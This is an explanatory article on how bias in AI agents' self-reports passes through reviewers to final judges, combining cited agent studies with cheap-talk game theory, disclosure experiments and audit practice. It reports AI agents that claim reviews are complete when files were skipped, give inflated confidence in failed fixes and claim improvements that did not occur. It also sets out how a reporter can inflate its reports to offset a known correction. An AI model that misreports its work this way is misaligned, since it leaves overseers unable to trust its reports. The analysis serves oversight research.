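# How bias in an AI system's reports survives partial correction by a reviewer before a final judge decides

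## Reporter, reviewer and judge: how bias passes through a chain

When an AI system does work that nobody can check in full, the people who depend on it often add a check before the final decision. The *reporter*, an AI system or a person, gives the first account of the facts. The *reviewer*, a human or another AI, checks that account and corrects some of it. The *judge*, also a human or an AI, makes the decision, mostly from what the reviewer passes on. Company audits have long worked in a similar way. Reviewers seldom catch everything, so part of the reporter's error usually reaches the judge. By then it may have grown, been cancelled by an opposite error, or become harder to spot.

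Suppose an AI coding agent rates its finished work on a 100-point scale, and its ratings are on average 10 points too high. An AI reviewer checks the code and revises the rating, and an engineer, the judge, decides whether to ship.

The 10 is invented, but AI agents do overstate their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve AI models file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, each small enough for the model to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent skipped at least one file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap in its final response. The researchers put no pressure on the agents to look good, and asked them to explain how they had scoped the review. They had also hidden defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed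 a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file, so a judge who trusted the claim would also have been too optimistic about the code.

### Directional bias and noise

*Directional bias* is error that leans the same way on average, while *noise* is error that goes up about as often as down. If the agent's ratings scatter by 20 points around their own average, a manager who averages 100 of them reduces the noise to about 2 points but leaves the 10-point lean unchanged. Averaging more reports of the same kind would not reduce the lean either.

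AI agents tend to be overconfident when they assess finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents estimate the chance that a proposed software fix was correct, on 100 repair tasks, with the same underlying model writing and assessing each fix. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, but only 35% of the fixes worked. If the errors were only noise, estimates would be too low about as often as they were too high. Across all the models and methods, however, 62% of the estimates for failed fixes were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful fixes were below 30%.

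An error that regular looks easy to fix: take 10 points off. Kaddour and colleagues tried something close to this. They fitted a correction curve to GPT's estimates, and the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual success) came down to 0.01, against 0.30 for agents with instructions to hunt for bugs. But fitting such a curve takes a set of cases with known outcomes, and a judge who cannot check the work may have very few. What the judge usually has is a guess about the reporter's lean. Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues, following an argument that Fischer and Verrecchia made in 2000, describe the same difficulty in company accounts: investors who are unsure of a manager's incentives cannot work back to the bias, and the manager's distortions act as extra noise. (Even people who do know about an adviser's bias tend to discount it too little.)

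Subtraction also fails when the report carries no information. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), an agent made 54 rounds of changes meant to raise a conversion rate, and claimed an improvement every time. In 56% of the rounds, the rate had stayed flat or dropped. Because the claim never varied, subtracting a constant from it cannot separate the rounds that raised the rate from those that didn't.

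### Why stronger systems get a reviewer

An engineer could skip the reviewer and read the code, but that becomes less practical as the work gets longer and the system gets better than the engineer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes legal contracts of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify even one. A second AI can look for flaws and point to a few lines that a human can judge quickly. The paper calls this *amplified oversight*. It is more commonly called *scalable oversight*, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as techniques that may let less capable systems oversee more capable ones.

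The lawyer saves time by reading only a few lines, but depends on the second AI having picked the right ones. Lawyers have biases too. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that humans may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, and suggest modelling those biases and correcting for them. The *Singapore Consensus* lists reliable oversight in the presence of systematic human error among its research frontiers, which implies that the problem is still unsolved.

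A simulation in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch It?* (2026) suggests that having the reporter check itself is nearly useless. In the simulation, AI agents allocated scarce resources under five audited policies. An agent auditing its own decisions flagged well under 1% of them, while a separate auditing agent flagged between 7% and 62% of the same class of decisions, depending on the policy.

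### The chain in numbers

A small model illustrates what can happen to the bias. Its numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not fitted to data.

Say the code deserves 60. The report carries a bias *b* of 10, so it gives 70. The reviewer runs some tests and forms an estimate of its own, which carries a bias *c*. For now let *c* be zero, so the tests point to 60. The reviewer then mixes the two, putting a weight *k* on its own evidence and 1 − *k* on the report. With *k* = 0.6 the revised rating is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 60 = 64. In general the reviewer's output carries a bias of

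(1 − *k*)*b* + *kc*

When *c* is zero, *k* is the *correction rate*, the share of the reporter's bias that the reviewer removes. The 4 points still in the rating are the *leftover bias*.

The judge has some evidence that never passed through the chain. Perhaps the engineer spends an afternoon using the software. Assume that this evidence is unbiased, which is generous, and call the weight the judge gives it *h*, the *own-evidence weight*. The judge's final error is then

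(1 − *h*) × [(1 − *k*)*b* + *kc*]

With *h* = 0.5 the judge lands halfway between 64 and 60, at 62, and is 2 points off. Ten points have become two.

*A Theory of Financial Media* (Goldman, Martel and Schneemeier, 2020) models almost the same chain in economics. A company's manager adds a bias *b* to an announcement about the firm's value. A journalist removes a share α of the bias, and readers receive the true value plus (1 − α)*b* and take it at face value. Other, informed traders read the announcement directly and correct for all of the bias. The share price ends up too high by (1 − α)*b* multiplied by the readers' share of these two groups. The informed traders' share corresponds to *h*, and α corresponds to *k*.

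The favorable result of 2 points depends on the reviewer's bias, the reporter's bias and the correction rate all staying constant, and each can change.

If *c*, the bias in the reviewer's own evidence, is 6.67 points on the harsh side, the output bias is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 6.67, or about zero. The two errors cancel, and the judge receives a rating that is correct on average. They cancel only for this pair of biases. If the reporter improves and overstates by only 5 points while the reviewer stays equally harsh, the output underrates the work by 2 points. A model's bias can also change sign during a job. Kaddour and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 agents to estimate a job's chances of success while it was still under way. The estimates were 31 points too high a quarter of the way through and 10 points too low at three quarters, and the growing doubt hardly distinguished the jobs that would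 fail from those that would succeed.

If the reviewer shares the reporter's bias, so that *c* = *b* = 10, the output is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 10, and all 10 points survive. Even if the reviewer works hard and puts 60% of the weight on its own tests, the bias remains because those tests have the same bias. Something like this is likely when a model checks another copy of itself, as in the GPT-5.2-Codex estimates of 73%. Different AI models also tend to share errors, so using a reviewer from another company is only a partial remedy.

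The reporter can also adapt. If it expects the reviewer to remove 60% of any overstatement, it can overstate by 25 points, which leaves the full 10 points (0.4 × 25) after review. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, derives this kind of inflation in a model where a sender wants to look better than it is but faces a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. The receiver expects exaggeration and marks claims down, so an honest sender would look worse than it is, and nearly every sender inflates. Kartik's receiver knows about the inflation and adjusts for it, so the sender does not systematically deceive it, but a reviewer stuck at *k* = 0.6 does not adjust. The top of the rating scale also limits how far the coding agent can inflate. Code worth 80 cannot get a rating of 105, so claims for good work bunch together at 100, much as Kartik's highest types all send the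 highest messages. An AI reporter could inflate without planning to, because training that rewarded it according to the judge's final score would push it in the same direction.

In Goldman and colleagues' model, the manager does not bias the announcement when there is no journalist, because the only traders who see it can correct for the bias. A journalist brings the announcement to readers who can be misled, which gives the manager a reason to bias it. The manager adds more bias when the journalist is more skilled, because skilled journalists are more likely to run the story. Readers are still better off on average, because a slightly rosy account of the firm is more useful to them than no account. In the journal version, *A theory of financial media* (Goldman, Martel and Schneemeier, 2022), more manipulation still occurs alongside more informative prices.

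*k* is an average over many cases, so it hides how unevenly the reviewer corrects them. A reviewer who removes all the bias from two thirds of the reports and never opens the rest has the same average *k* as one who removes two thirds of the bias from every report. In the triage simulation, the auditor's judgement held up under a heavy load on the cases it reached, but it reached only 65.6% of cases with a first-come, first-served queue. Putting risky cases first raised that to 91.7%. A case that no auditor opened can look the same from outside as one that passed the audit.

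Correction rates may also fall over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate for this code rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the period. The rise in approval of AI code followed each reviewer's experience rather than the calendar date, so steady improvement in the code is a less likely explanation. The study did not measure how many errors got through, so a fall in *k* can only be inferred from the fall in effort.

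### When a weak review does harm

So far the judge has kept *h* at 0.5 whatever the reviewer did, but real judges may be less careful once they know that somebody has already checked the report. An engineer working alone with *h* = 0.5 takes in half of the reporter's 10 points and is 5 points off. If a weak reviewer with *k* = 0.3 checks the report first, and the engineer, reassured, cuts *h* to 0.1, the reviewer passes on 7 points and the engineer takes in nine tenths of them. The final error is then 6.3 points, compared with 5 without the reviewer.

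The same review can therefore look good or bad depending on the baseline. It reduced the bias reaching the judge from 10 points to 7, but the final decision was 6.3 points off, when it would have been 5 points off without a reviewer. Evaluating only the reviewer's edits would show the improvement over the original report but not that the judge would have done better alone.

| Case (*h* = 0.5 unless stated) | Bias in the report | Bias reaching the judge | Judge's final error |
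|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| *k* = 0.6, *c* = 0 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| *k* = 0.6, *c* = −6.67 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| *k* = 0.6, *c* = *b* | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| *k* = 0.6, reporter inflates | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| *k* = 0.3, judge relaxes to *h* = 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 6.3 |

Suppose the inflating reporter would have added only 10 points of bias without a reviewer, but adds 25 because it expects a correction. The reviewer removes 15 points, which leaves the judge with the same 10 points of bias as if there had been no review. Counting the points removed would therefore make the reviewer look effective even though it did not help the judge.

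A correction rate of 0.3 in the harm case is plausible. When Kaddour and colleagues told their GPT agents to look for bugs, the agents' overestimate of 38 points fell by 11 or 12, a cut of about 0.3. This is only loosely comparable to a reviewer's correction, because the same model produced the lower estimates under new instructions. The drop in *h* from 0.5 to 0.1 is harder to defend. With *k* = 0.3 and *c* = 0, the review does harm only if *h* falls below about 0.29. If the reviewer removes a larger share of the bias than the judge would have removed alone, so that *k* is above the judge's original *h*, the review cannot do harm, however little the judge then corrects.

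Experiments find real but milder relaxation. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects on pictures of circuit boards, some alone and some after a robot had apparently marked the defects it found. The robot's marks were perfect until the last round, when it missed five defects. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Both groups uncovered almost all of each board, so the students working after the robot seem to have looked less attentively. Applying that drop of about a fifth to *h* lowers the engineer's value from 0.5 to about 0.39, though this is a rough translation because a detection rate is not a weight on evidence. The final error with the weak reviewer is then 4.25 points, still slightly better than 5.

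Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, supports the same conclusion. People who searched images for rare targets spent less time on each image when they could see a first inspector's marks, though the pairs still found more targets than people working alone. Second inspectors who could not see the marks did not reduce their effort, which is a reason for a judge to look at the evidence before reading the review. Some earlier studies that Cymek surveys found no clear benefit from a second person. In two aviation studies, pairs caught no more autopilot failures than individuals did, and in a simulated chemical plant, pairs together did not check significantly more than individuals. Those results would make the second person useless but not harmful. They also concern missed items, which are not quite the same as biased ratings.

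### How leftover bias gets harder to see

A judge who suspects that the chain is biased can rate some cases from the original evidence, without looking at the report or the review. Each of these ratings is a *direct check*. If the chain is unbiased, the difference between its ratings and the judge's should average close to zero. How many direct checks does the judge need to detect a bias?

Let *s* be the noise in that gap, measured as a standard deviation. Over *n* checks the noise in the average gap shrinks to *s*/√*n*. A test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time needs the average to sit 1.96 of those units from zero, and an 80% chance of catching a real bias needs another 0.84. So the bias *d* has to be about 2.8 times *s*/√*n*, and squaring gives

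*n* ≈ 7.85 *s*²/*d*²

With *s* = 20, a bias of 10 points takes 32 direct checks to find. A reviewer with *k* = 0.6 cuts the bias to 4 points, which take 197 checks to find. A reviewer with *k* = 0.9 cuts it to 1 point, which takes 3,140. The number of checks grows as 1/(1 − *k*)², so halving the bias that remains after review quadruples the checks needed to find it.

A smaller bias does less damage per decision, but it can do more in total because it takes longer to detect. Suppose decisions simply follow the rating and the judge directly checks one case in ten. With the unreviewed bias, 320 decisions are made before the judge completes the 32 checks needed for a good chance of noticing it, and the overstatements total 3,200 points. With the reviewed bias, 1,970 decisions are made by the equivalent point, and the overstatements total 7,880 points. If harm grows in proportion to the error,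 the reviewed chain does more damage before anyone has a good chance of noticing. If harm grows with the square of the error, the two chains do about the same damage.

Review may also reduce noise, which makes up part of the difference. If the reviewer's own evidence is as noisy as the report and the two are independent, mixing them at *k* = 0.6 lowers *s* from 20 to about 14.4, and a 4-point bias then takes 103 checks instead of 197. If the reviewer's evidence had no noise, *s* would fall to 8 and the count would return to 32. With *c* = 0, 32 is the minimum, and any noise in the judge's own direct checks keeps the count higher.

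A judge who checks only the answers the reviewer has flagged will learn nothing about the errors the reviewer let through. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) sets out a protocol in which the judge checks every flagged answer and a random sample of the unflagged ones. The protocol gives each sampled unflagged answer more weight to make up for those the judge hasn't seen. This gives a fair estimate of what the judge would say about all the answers, though the judge can be wrong.

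It also matters which document the judge compares with the evidence. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, uses the word *masking* for corrected output that hides how weak the original producer is. In one worked example, an agent gets 67% of its tasks right and a corrector catches 70% of the errors. The delivered work is then 90% right, so anyone who sees only that work will overrate the agent by about a third. The support for the theory comes from simulations in which agents never adapt to the corrector, but Azevedo's main advice, to log results both before and after correction, takes little effort and fits the coding agent well. To detect the 10-point lean, a judge needs 32 direct checks when comparing them with the agent's original ratings and 197 when comparing them with the reviewed ratings.

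We can't tell from the log alone how much bias is left. If the reviewer's logged corrections take 6 points off on average, the reporter could be 10 points too high, leaving 4 points of bias after review, or 20 points too high, leaving 14.

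## Advisers with a known bias: theory and the coin-jar experiments

Even a judge who knows the exact size of the reporter's bias can't simply subtract it, because the reporter can inflate its reports to offset the correction. Economists have studied this problem since *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which models an adviser who knows a fact and a judge who has to act on it. The model is called *cheap talk* because the adviser can send any message without penalty and the judge can't check it. Each side knows what the other wants. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behavior alone, the judge learns only which of several ranges the truth lies in, however exact the adviser's figures are.

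### What a known bias costs

In the standard example, the true value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The judge wants to choose an action equal to the true value, and the judge's loss is the square of the error. The adviser wants the action to be 0.2 above the true value. Jain and Roy (2026) set out the formulas in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*. Without advice, the judge picks 0.5 and has an expected loss of 1/12, or 0.0833.

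With a bias of 0.2, the adviser can send two believable messages. "Low" means that the truth is between 0 and 0.1, and "high" means that it is between 0.1 and 1. The judge answers each with the midpoint of its range, 0.05 or 0.55. An adviser who sees a true value of exactly 0.1 wants an action of 0.3, which is halfway between the two answers, and so is indifferent between them. The adviser prefers 0.05 for any lower value and 0.55 for any higher one, and so has no reason to lie. The judge's mean squared error within a range of length ℓ is ℓ²/12. Weighting the two ranges by their probabilities gives (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12 = 0.0608, which is about a quarter less than the loss without advice.

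A smaller bias would allow more messages, at least three if it is below 1/12. If the bias is above 1/4, nothing the adviser says is believable.

An unbiased decision can easily be less accurate than a biased one. The judge's actions in this example average 0.5, the same as the truth, so no directional bias remains, but they are imprecise and the loss is 0.0608. If the judge let the adviser decide instead, every action would be 0.2 too high, but the loss would be only 0.04. The judge can do better still by letting the adviser choose freely up to a cap, here 0.8, which reduces the loss to 0.0293. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) prove in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that this is the best of all binding rules. The judge has to commit to it in advance, because any judge who heard the adviser's choice would want to subtract 0.2, and an adviser who expected that would stop being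 candid.

### A mediator who adds noise

Goltsman and colleagues also consider a neutral mediator, who receives the adviser's report in private and makes a recommendation that the judge is free to ignore. The mediator has no independent evidence, unlike the reviewer in the chain model, who ran tests. The mediator can help only by adding noise, because relaying the report or holding parts of it back achieves nothing the adviser couldn't have done directly.

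Noise can help by making the adviser more willing to report low values. With a bias of 0.2, one optimal rule has the mediator recommend 0.2 whenever the adviser reports a value below 0.2. For any higher report, the mediator recommends 0.6 fifteen times out of sixteen and 0.2 the remaining time. These occasional high cases raise the average true value behind a low recommendation from 0.1 to 0.2, so the judge follows it. A low report now leads to an action of 0.2, which is closer to what the adviser wants than the 0.05 it led to under direct advice. The adviser is therefore willing to report low for true values up to 0.2 instead of only up to 0.1. The gain from more candid reports outweighs the loss from the noise, and the expected loss falls to 0.0533.

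A mediator improves on direct conversation only when the adviser's bias is moderate. Goltsman and colleagues show that for biases below 1/8, two rounds of conversation between adviser and judge do as well as any mediator. No mediator can help when the bias is above 1/2.

### When a biased go-between helps

Real reviewers are rarely neutral, but Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, proves that for any bias in the adviser, some self-interested mediator serves the judge as well as the best neutral one.

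Formulas in *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2011) make it possible to identify that mediator. For an adviser who wants the action 0.2 too high, the mediator is a go-between who wants it 0.2 too low. When this go-between hears "high", the truth averages 0.6, so the go-between would like the action to be 0.4. Because 0.4 is equally far from 0.2 and 0.6, the go-between is willing to pass on "low" one time in sixteen. This reproduces the neutral mediator's rule, and the loss is again 0.0533.

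| Arrangement (adviser's bias 0.2) | Judge's action | Average lean | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0833 |
| Direct advice | 0.05 or 0.55 | 0 | 0.0608 |
| Best neutral mediator | 0.2 or 0.6 | 0 | 0.0533 |
| Go-between with bias −0.2 | 0.2 or 0.6 | 0 | 0.0533 |
| Adviser decides | truth + 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0400 |
| Adviser decides, up to a cap of 0.8 | truth + 0.2, at most 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.0293 |

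This is a different kind of cancelling from the one in the chain model, where a harsh reviewer took points off a generous report. Here the judge already allows for the adviser's lean, and there is nothing left to take off. The go-between's opposite interest makes it willing to blur the message, and the blurring makes the adviser more candid. (AI debaters with opposed goals are another case again, because each of them speaks to the judge directly.)

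The match between +0.2 and −0.2 is a coincidence. In the same formulas, the best go-between for an adviser with bias *b* between 1/8 and 1/2 has an opposite bias of (1 − 2*b*)/3, which shrinks as the adviser's bias grows. An adviser with a bias of 0.3 can tell the judge nothing directly. A go-between who leans 0.13 the other way gets some information through and lowers the loss from 0.0833 to 0.07, but one who leans 0.3 the other way gets nothing through. With an adviser at 0.2, a go-between improves on direct advice only if its opposite bias is between 0.15 and 0.25. A go-between with a bias beyond 0.25 in either direction lets no information through.

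Even a go-between with the ideal bias may not help, because there are also equilibria in which it simply relays the adviser's two messages, for a loss of 0.0608, or in which everyone ignores everyone else. Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013), in *Hierarchical cheap talk*, prove that as long as nobody randomizes, a chain of go-betweens can never tell the judge more than direct advice would, and the order of the go-betweens makes no difference. Neither result holds once they randomize. But a go-between who is indifferent between two messages has no obvious reason to mix them in exactly the right proportion. The appendix shows that deliberate mixing isn't needed if the others are slightly unsure of the go-between's bias. The go-between then sends one message if its bias is below a threshold and the other if it is above, which produces the right proportions. The theory doesn't show whether any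 actual reviewer's bias falls in the useful range.

A mediator biased in the same direction as the adviser can still improve communication, but only where direct advice would already have conveyed some information. *A strategic mediator who is biased into the same direction* shows this in a version of the model that uses separate steps instead of a continuous scale.

### Adding a second go-between

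Whether a second go-between changes the answer depends on where it is placed. Ambrus and colleagues give an example with an adviser whose bias is only 0.1 and go-betweens whose bias is 0.8. Speaking directly, the adviser could tell the judge whether the truth was above or below 0.3. A single go-between would always report "above", so the judge would learn nothing. If the adviser instead tells two such go-betweens at the same time, and each reports to the judge separately, the judge can respond to any disagreement by assuming the worst and choosing 0, which both go-betweens would hate. Neither wants to cause a disagreement, so both pass on the truth. The arrangement fails if both tell the same lie, because the judge then sees no disagreement to punish. Correlated errors would defeat it in the same way.

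Mediators in sequence can also deter each other from blurring information. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators*, Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2022) assume instead that everyone publicly commits in advance to a rule for handling information, and that mediators can only blur what they receive. In one of their examples, the question is yes or no, the odds are even, and the adviser wants the judge to know the answer. A mediator acting alone would blur the answer, leaving the judge certain of "yes" a third of the time and 25% confident in it otherwise. They then add a second mediator, who gains nothing from a judge who is 25% confident and would blur that message further. The first mediator no longer benefits from blurring the answer, so both mediators pass it on in full.

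Arieli and colleagues also prove that a single mediator never benefits the sender, but it can benefit the judge. In another of their examples, again with even odds, the sender alone would leave the judge either 20% or 80% confident. With a mediator, the sender's best policy leaves the judge either 14% or 80% confident. The sender has to reveal more so that the mediator doesn't want to blur the information, which makes the sender worse off and the judge better informed.

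None of these go-betweens can look at the facts, which limits what they can do. Corrao and Dai (2026), in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, study senders who want the same thing whatever the truth is, such as a seller who only wants sales. They compare a mediator who relies on the sender's word with one who can verify it, and prove that whenever the mediator who can verify would get the sender more than direct talk, the one who can't gets the sender less than the one who can. In their example, a seller on a platform has three potential buyers, two who want one kind of product and one who wants another. If one product in six is of the second kind, the seller can expect 2 sales by talking to the buyers directly, 2.25 through a platform that cannot check, and 2.5 through one that can. The comparison separates what a reviewer adds by filtering from what it adds by checking, though it measures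 the seller's gains and not how well the buyers choose.

### The coin jars

All of these judges know the bias and respond to it perfectly. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested how real people respond when they learn of an adviser's conflict of interest. The fullest account is Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. In the experiments, the adviser reports directly to the judge, with no reviewer in between, and the only corrective is a warning about the adviser's incentives.

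The 147 participants were undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. Some were estimators, who guessed the value of six jars of coins, and the rest were advisers. The jars held between $10.01 and $27.06, with an average of $18.16. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that every jar held between $10 and $30. Estimators didn't know this range. They read an adviser's written suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away while an experimenter carried it across the room.

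Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for larger misses, and nothing if they were off by more than $5. One group of advisers was paid on the same scale, so they benefited when their estimators were accurate. The other advisers earned more the further their estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50 for an overestimate of more than $5. For half of these conflicted advisers, the estimator saw a note in large bold print under the suggestion, disclosing that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimate was. Every adviser also gave a private best guess, with a bonus for accuracy, so the experimenters could compare advisers' beliefs with their suggestions.

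| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private guess | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus private guess | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

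(The figures leave out two suggestions from a single adviser, one of one cent and one of $4,000.)

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration, from $3.32 to $7.10. Estimators discounted the suggestions more when they saw the warning, guessing $6.02 below them on average, compared with $3.35 without it. But the suggestions had risen by $4.00 and the discount by only $2.67, so the guesses ended up $1.33 higher. The estimators' errors grew by about 30%, and the advisers' earnings rose from $1.50 to $1.86 a round.

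The larger errors and the greater exaggeration are statistically significant, but the larger discount and the higher guesses are not and could be chance. With disclosure, the average guess was $18.14, almost exactly the true average of $18.16, so by the definitions used here the guesses had no directional bias. The errors grew because guesses missed by more in both directions. The average was close to the true value because nearly everyone underestimated the jars, so inflated advice was often closer to the truth by accident. Cain therefore also measured errors against the unconflicted advisers' own estimates of the jars' value. By that measure, disclosure still raised the average error, from $4.52 to $6.20.

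### House prices: separating the two effects

A second experiment removed the oddity by using house prices, which people judge better. Cain and colleagues had 261 people estimate the sale prices of four houses near the university. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Estimators had a photo, a map and basic facts about each house, and could take as long as they liked. Advisers also had the tax valuation and the prices of comparable homes. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and conflicted advisers in the disclosure group had to write out the warning by hand.

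Without disclosure, the conflicted advisers' suggestions were about $46,000 above the sale price, and the estimators took off about $15,000, or a third. With disclosure the suggestions were about $64,000 too high, and the estimators took off about $26,000, or 40%. In the terms of the chain model, the correction rate went up and so did the leftover bias, from about $31,000 to about $39,000. (Not all of that comes from the conflict of interest. Even advisers paid for accuracy came in about $14,000 too high.)

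If the advisers had ignored the disclosure and the estimators had still taken off 40%, the leftover bias would have been roughly $27,500, a little lower than without a warning. The warning therefore did improve the estimators' correction, though they still discounted far too little. Disclosure was harmful because of the advisers' response, which added almost $12,000 to the leftover bias. The rise in the estimates could be due to chance, but the estimators' pay fell significantly, from $1.37 to $0.87 a house.

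People tend to discount biased advice too little, even after warnings or feedback. Cain and Moore gave 112 students general-knowledge questions along with a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up, some that it came from someone trying to push it down, and others that it was random. The suggestions pulled answers towards them, and none of the warnings made a detectable difference. Feedback didn't solve the problem in the coin-jar or house-price studies either, though the estimators had only two or three rounds to learn from.

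The exaggeration is harder to explain, and Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, propose two mechanisms. Advisers who expect their advice to be discounted may inflate it to compensate (*strategic exaggeration*), or advisers may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned (*moral licensing*). Loewenstein and his coauthors concede that strategic exaggeration makes little sense for a purely selfish adviser, who would already be exaggerating as much as possible. It makes more sense if something already restrains advisers, such as the lying costs in Kartik's model. The evidence for strategic exaggeration is mixed. In a follow-up study, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down because they expected people who knew about the conflict to discount obviously exaggerated advice.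 Moral licensing had stronger support, because participants rated deliberately misleading advice as less unethical when a disclosure came before it.

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which advisers earned a prize if another person chose the worse of two lotteries. Of those advised to choose the worse lottery, 52% did so when they didn't know about the adviser's interest, and 81% did so when the adviser had told them about it. Those who had been told trusted the advice less but felt awkward about turning it down. The effect was much weaker when the information came privately from someone other than the adviser.

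### Experiments in which disclosure helped

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, began by reproducing the harm from disclosure. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and learned that exactly 409 were filled. Their partners saw only nine of the dots and had to estimate how many in the whole grid were filled. Advisers with a conflict of interest overstated the number by 29 on average when the conflict was not disclosed and by 92 when it was. Their partners' estimates were 14 too high without disclosure and 100 too high with it. Partners who were told of the conflict reported less trust in the advice, but on average they didn't discount it at all.

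Sah and Loewenstein then let advisers turn down the conflict of interest. 63% accepted it when they would not have to disclose it, but only 33% did when they would. The average overstatement was 62 dots without disclosure and 8 with it, and the share of partners who got within 10 dots of the right answer rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, advisers showed the same reluctance even when disclosure was voluntary. Disclosure worked here by leading more advisers to turn down the conflict before they gave any advice.

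Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review three studies in which disclosure reduced bias even though advisers were not given a way to avoid the conflict of interest. Koch and Schmidt found this effect when advisers had reputations and the people they advised got feedback. Church and Kuang found it when investors could punish bad advice, and Sah found it when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first.

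Cain and Banker object that all three studies depend on lies that were unrealistically easy to identify. Koch and Schmidt told their advisers the true value to within a narrow range, and many gave figures outside it, so the feedback exposed them as liars. In Church and Kuang's experiment, an investor only had to ask for a sanction, and the system punished the adviser if the advice had been bad. Sah's medical advisers knew that the option they recommended was clearly the worse one. But a doctor who overprescribes a sponsor's drug usually believes in the drug, so there may be no lie to identify, and a patient who learns of the sponsorship learns only that the doctor might be biased.

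Cain is defending his own earlier results, but his objection is a good one, and the dot experiment helps to narrow it. Those advisers knew the exact number, so any overstatement was deliberate, but their partners had no way of finding out, and disclosure still backfired. Whether the judge can expose the bias afterwards seems to matter more than whether the adviser is aware of it. In that respect, the overconfident coding agents described earlier look more like the sincere doctor than like a liar who gets caught. The objection doesn't apply to Sah and Loewenstein's later experiments, where the benefit came from advisers who avoided the conflict of interest. But an AI system whose bias comes from its training can't avoid it in the same way.

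Loewenstein and colleagues also report a test of second opinions. People who received a single piece of conflicted advice took it more or less at face value, with or without disclosure, but those who also received advice from an unconflicted source gave the conflicted advice less weight. They did so only when the biased advice was visibly biased, each source was labeled as having a conflict or not, and both pieces of advice arrived together. A final judge who receives the report and the review already mixed into one account has no second opinion to compare it with.

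## Financial audit: partners who judge from a file their staff prepared

An audit partner signs the firm's opinion on a company's accounts, but other people do most of the checking. Kent, Arnold and Schmee describe the usual sequence. Staff carry out a test, record the evidence in *working papers*, draw a conclusion and pass the papers to a senior. Once the senior approves them, they go to a manager, and the partner makes the final decision. Seniors also write their own papers, so in many experiments a senior is the reporter (auditors say *preparer*) and a manager is the reviewer. Most of these experiments cover only one step in this sequence, usually from preparer to manager.

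The file a partner reads contains only some of the evidence the staff saw. In one experiment, described below, auditors had 126 items of evidence about a client and recorded between 21 and 52 of them on average, depending on the form they had to fill in. A partner who relies on such a file can reach the wrong judgment because the preparer claimed more than the evidence supports or left evidence out.

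### Overstatement and omission

Suppose a customer owes the client a large sum, and the auditors have to judge whether the customer will pay. The staff find ten relevant facts, six encouraging and four worrying. One preparer records all ten and concludes that payment is practically certain. The manager can reread the facts and make the conclusion less confident.

Another preparer records the six encouraging facts and only one of the four worrying ones, and draws the same conclusion. The manager rereads the seven facts and agrees, because they support it. An honest preparer with a healthier customer could have written the same file, so the manager can't tell from it that three facts are missing. The manager could lower every file's assessment of the customer on suspicion, but that would make the honest ones too pessimistic.

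The chain model gives the same answer. Split the report's bias *b* into *u*, the part that comes from overstating the recorded evidence, and *m*, the part that comes from leaving evidence out. A reviewer who has only the file forms an estimate that already carries the bias *m*, so *c* = *m*. The bias after review is then

(1 − *k*)(*u* + *m*) + *km* = (1 − *k*)*u* + *m*

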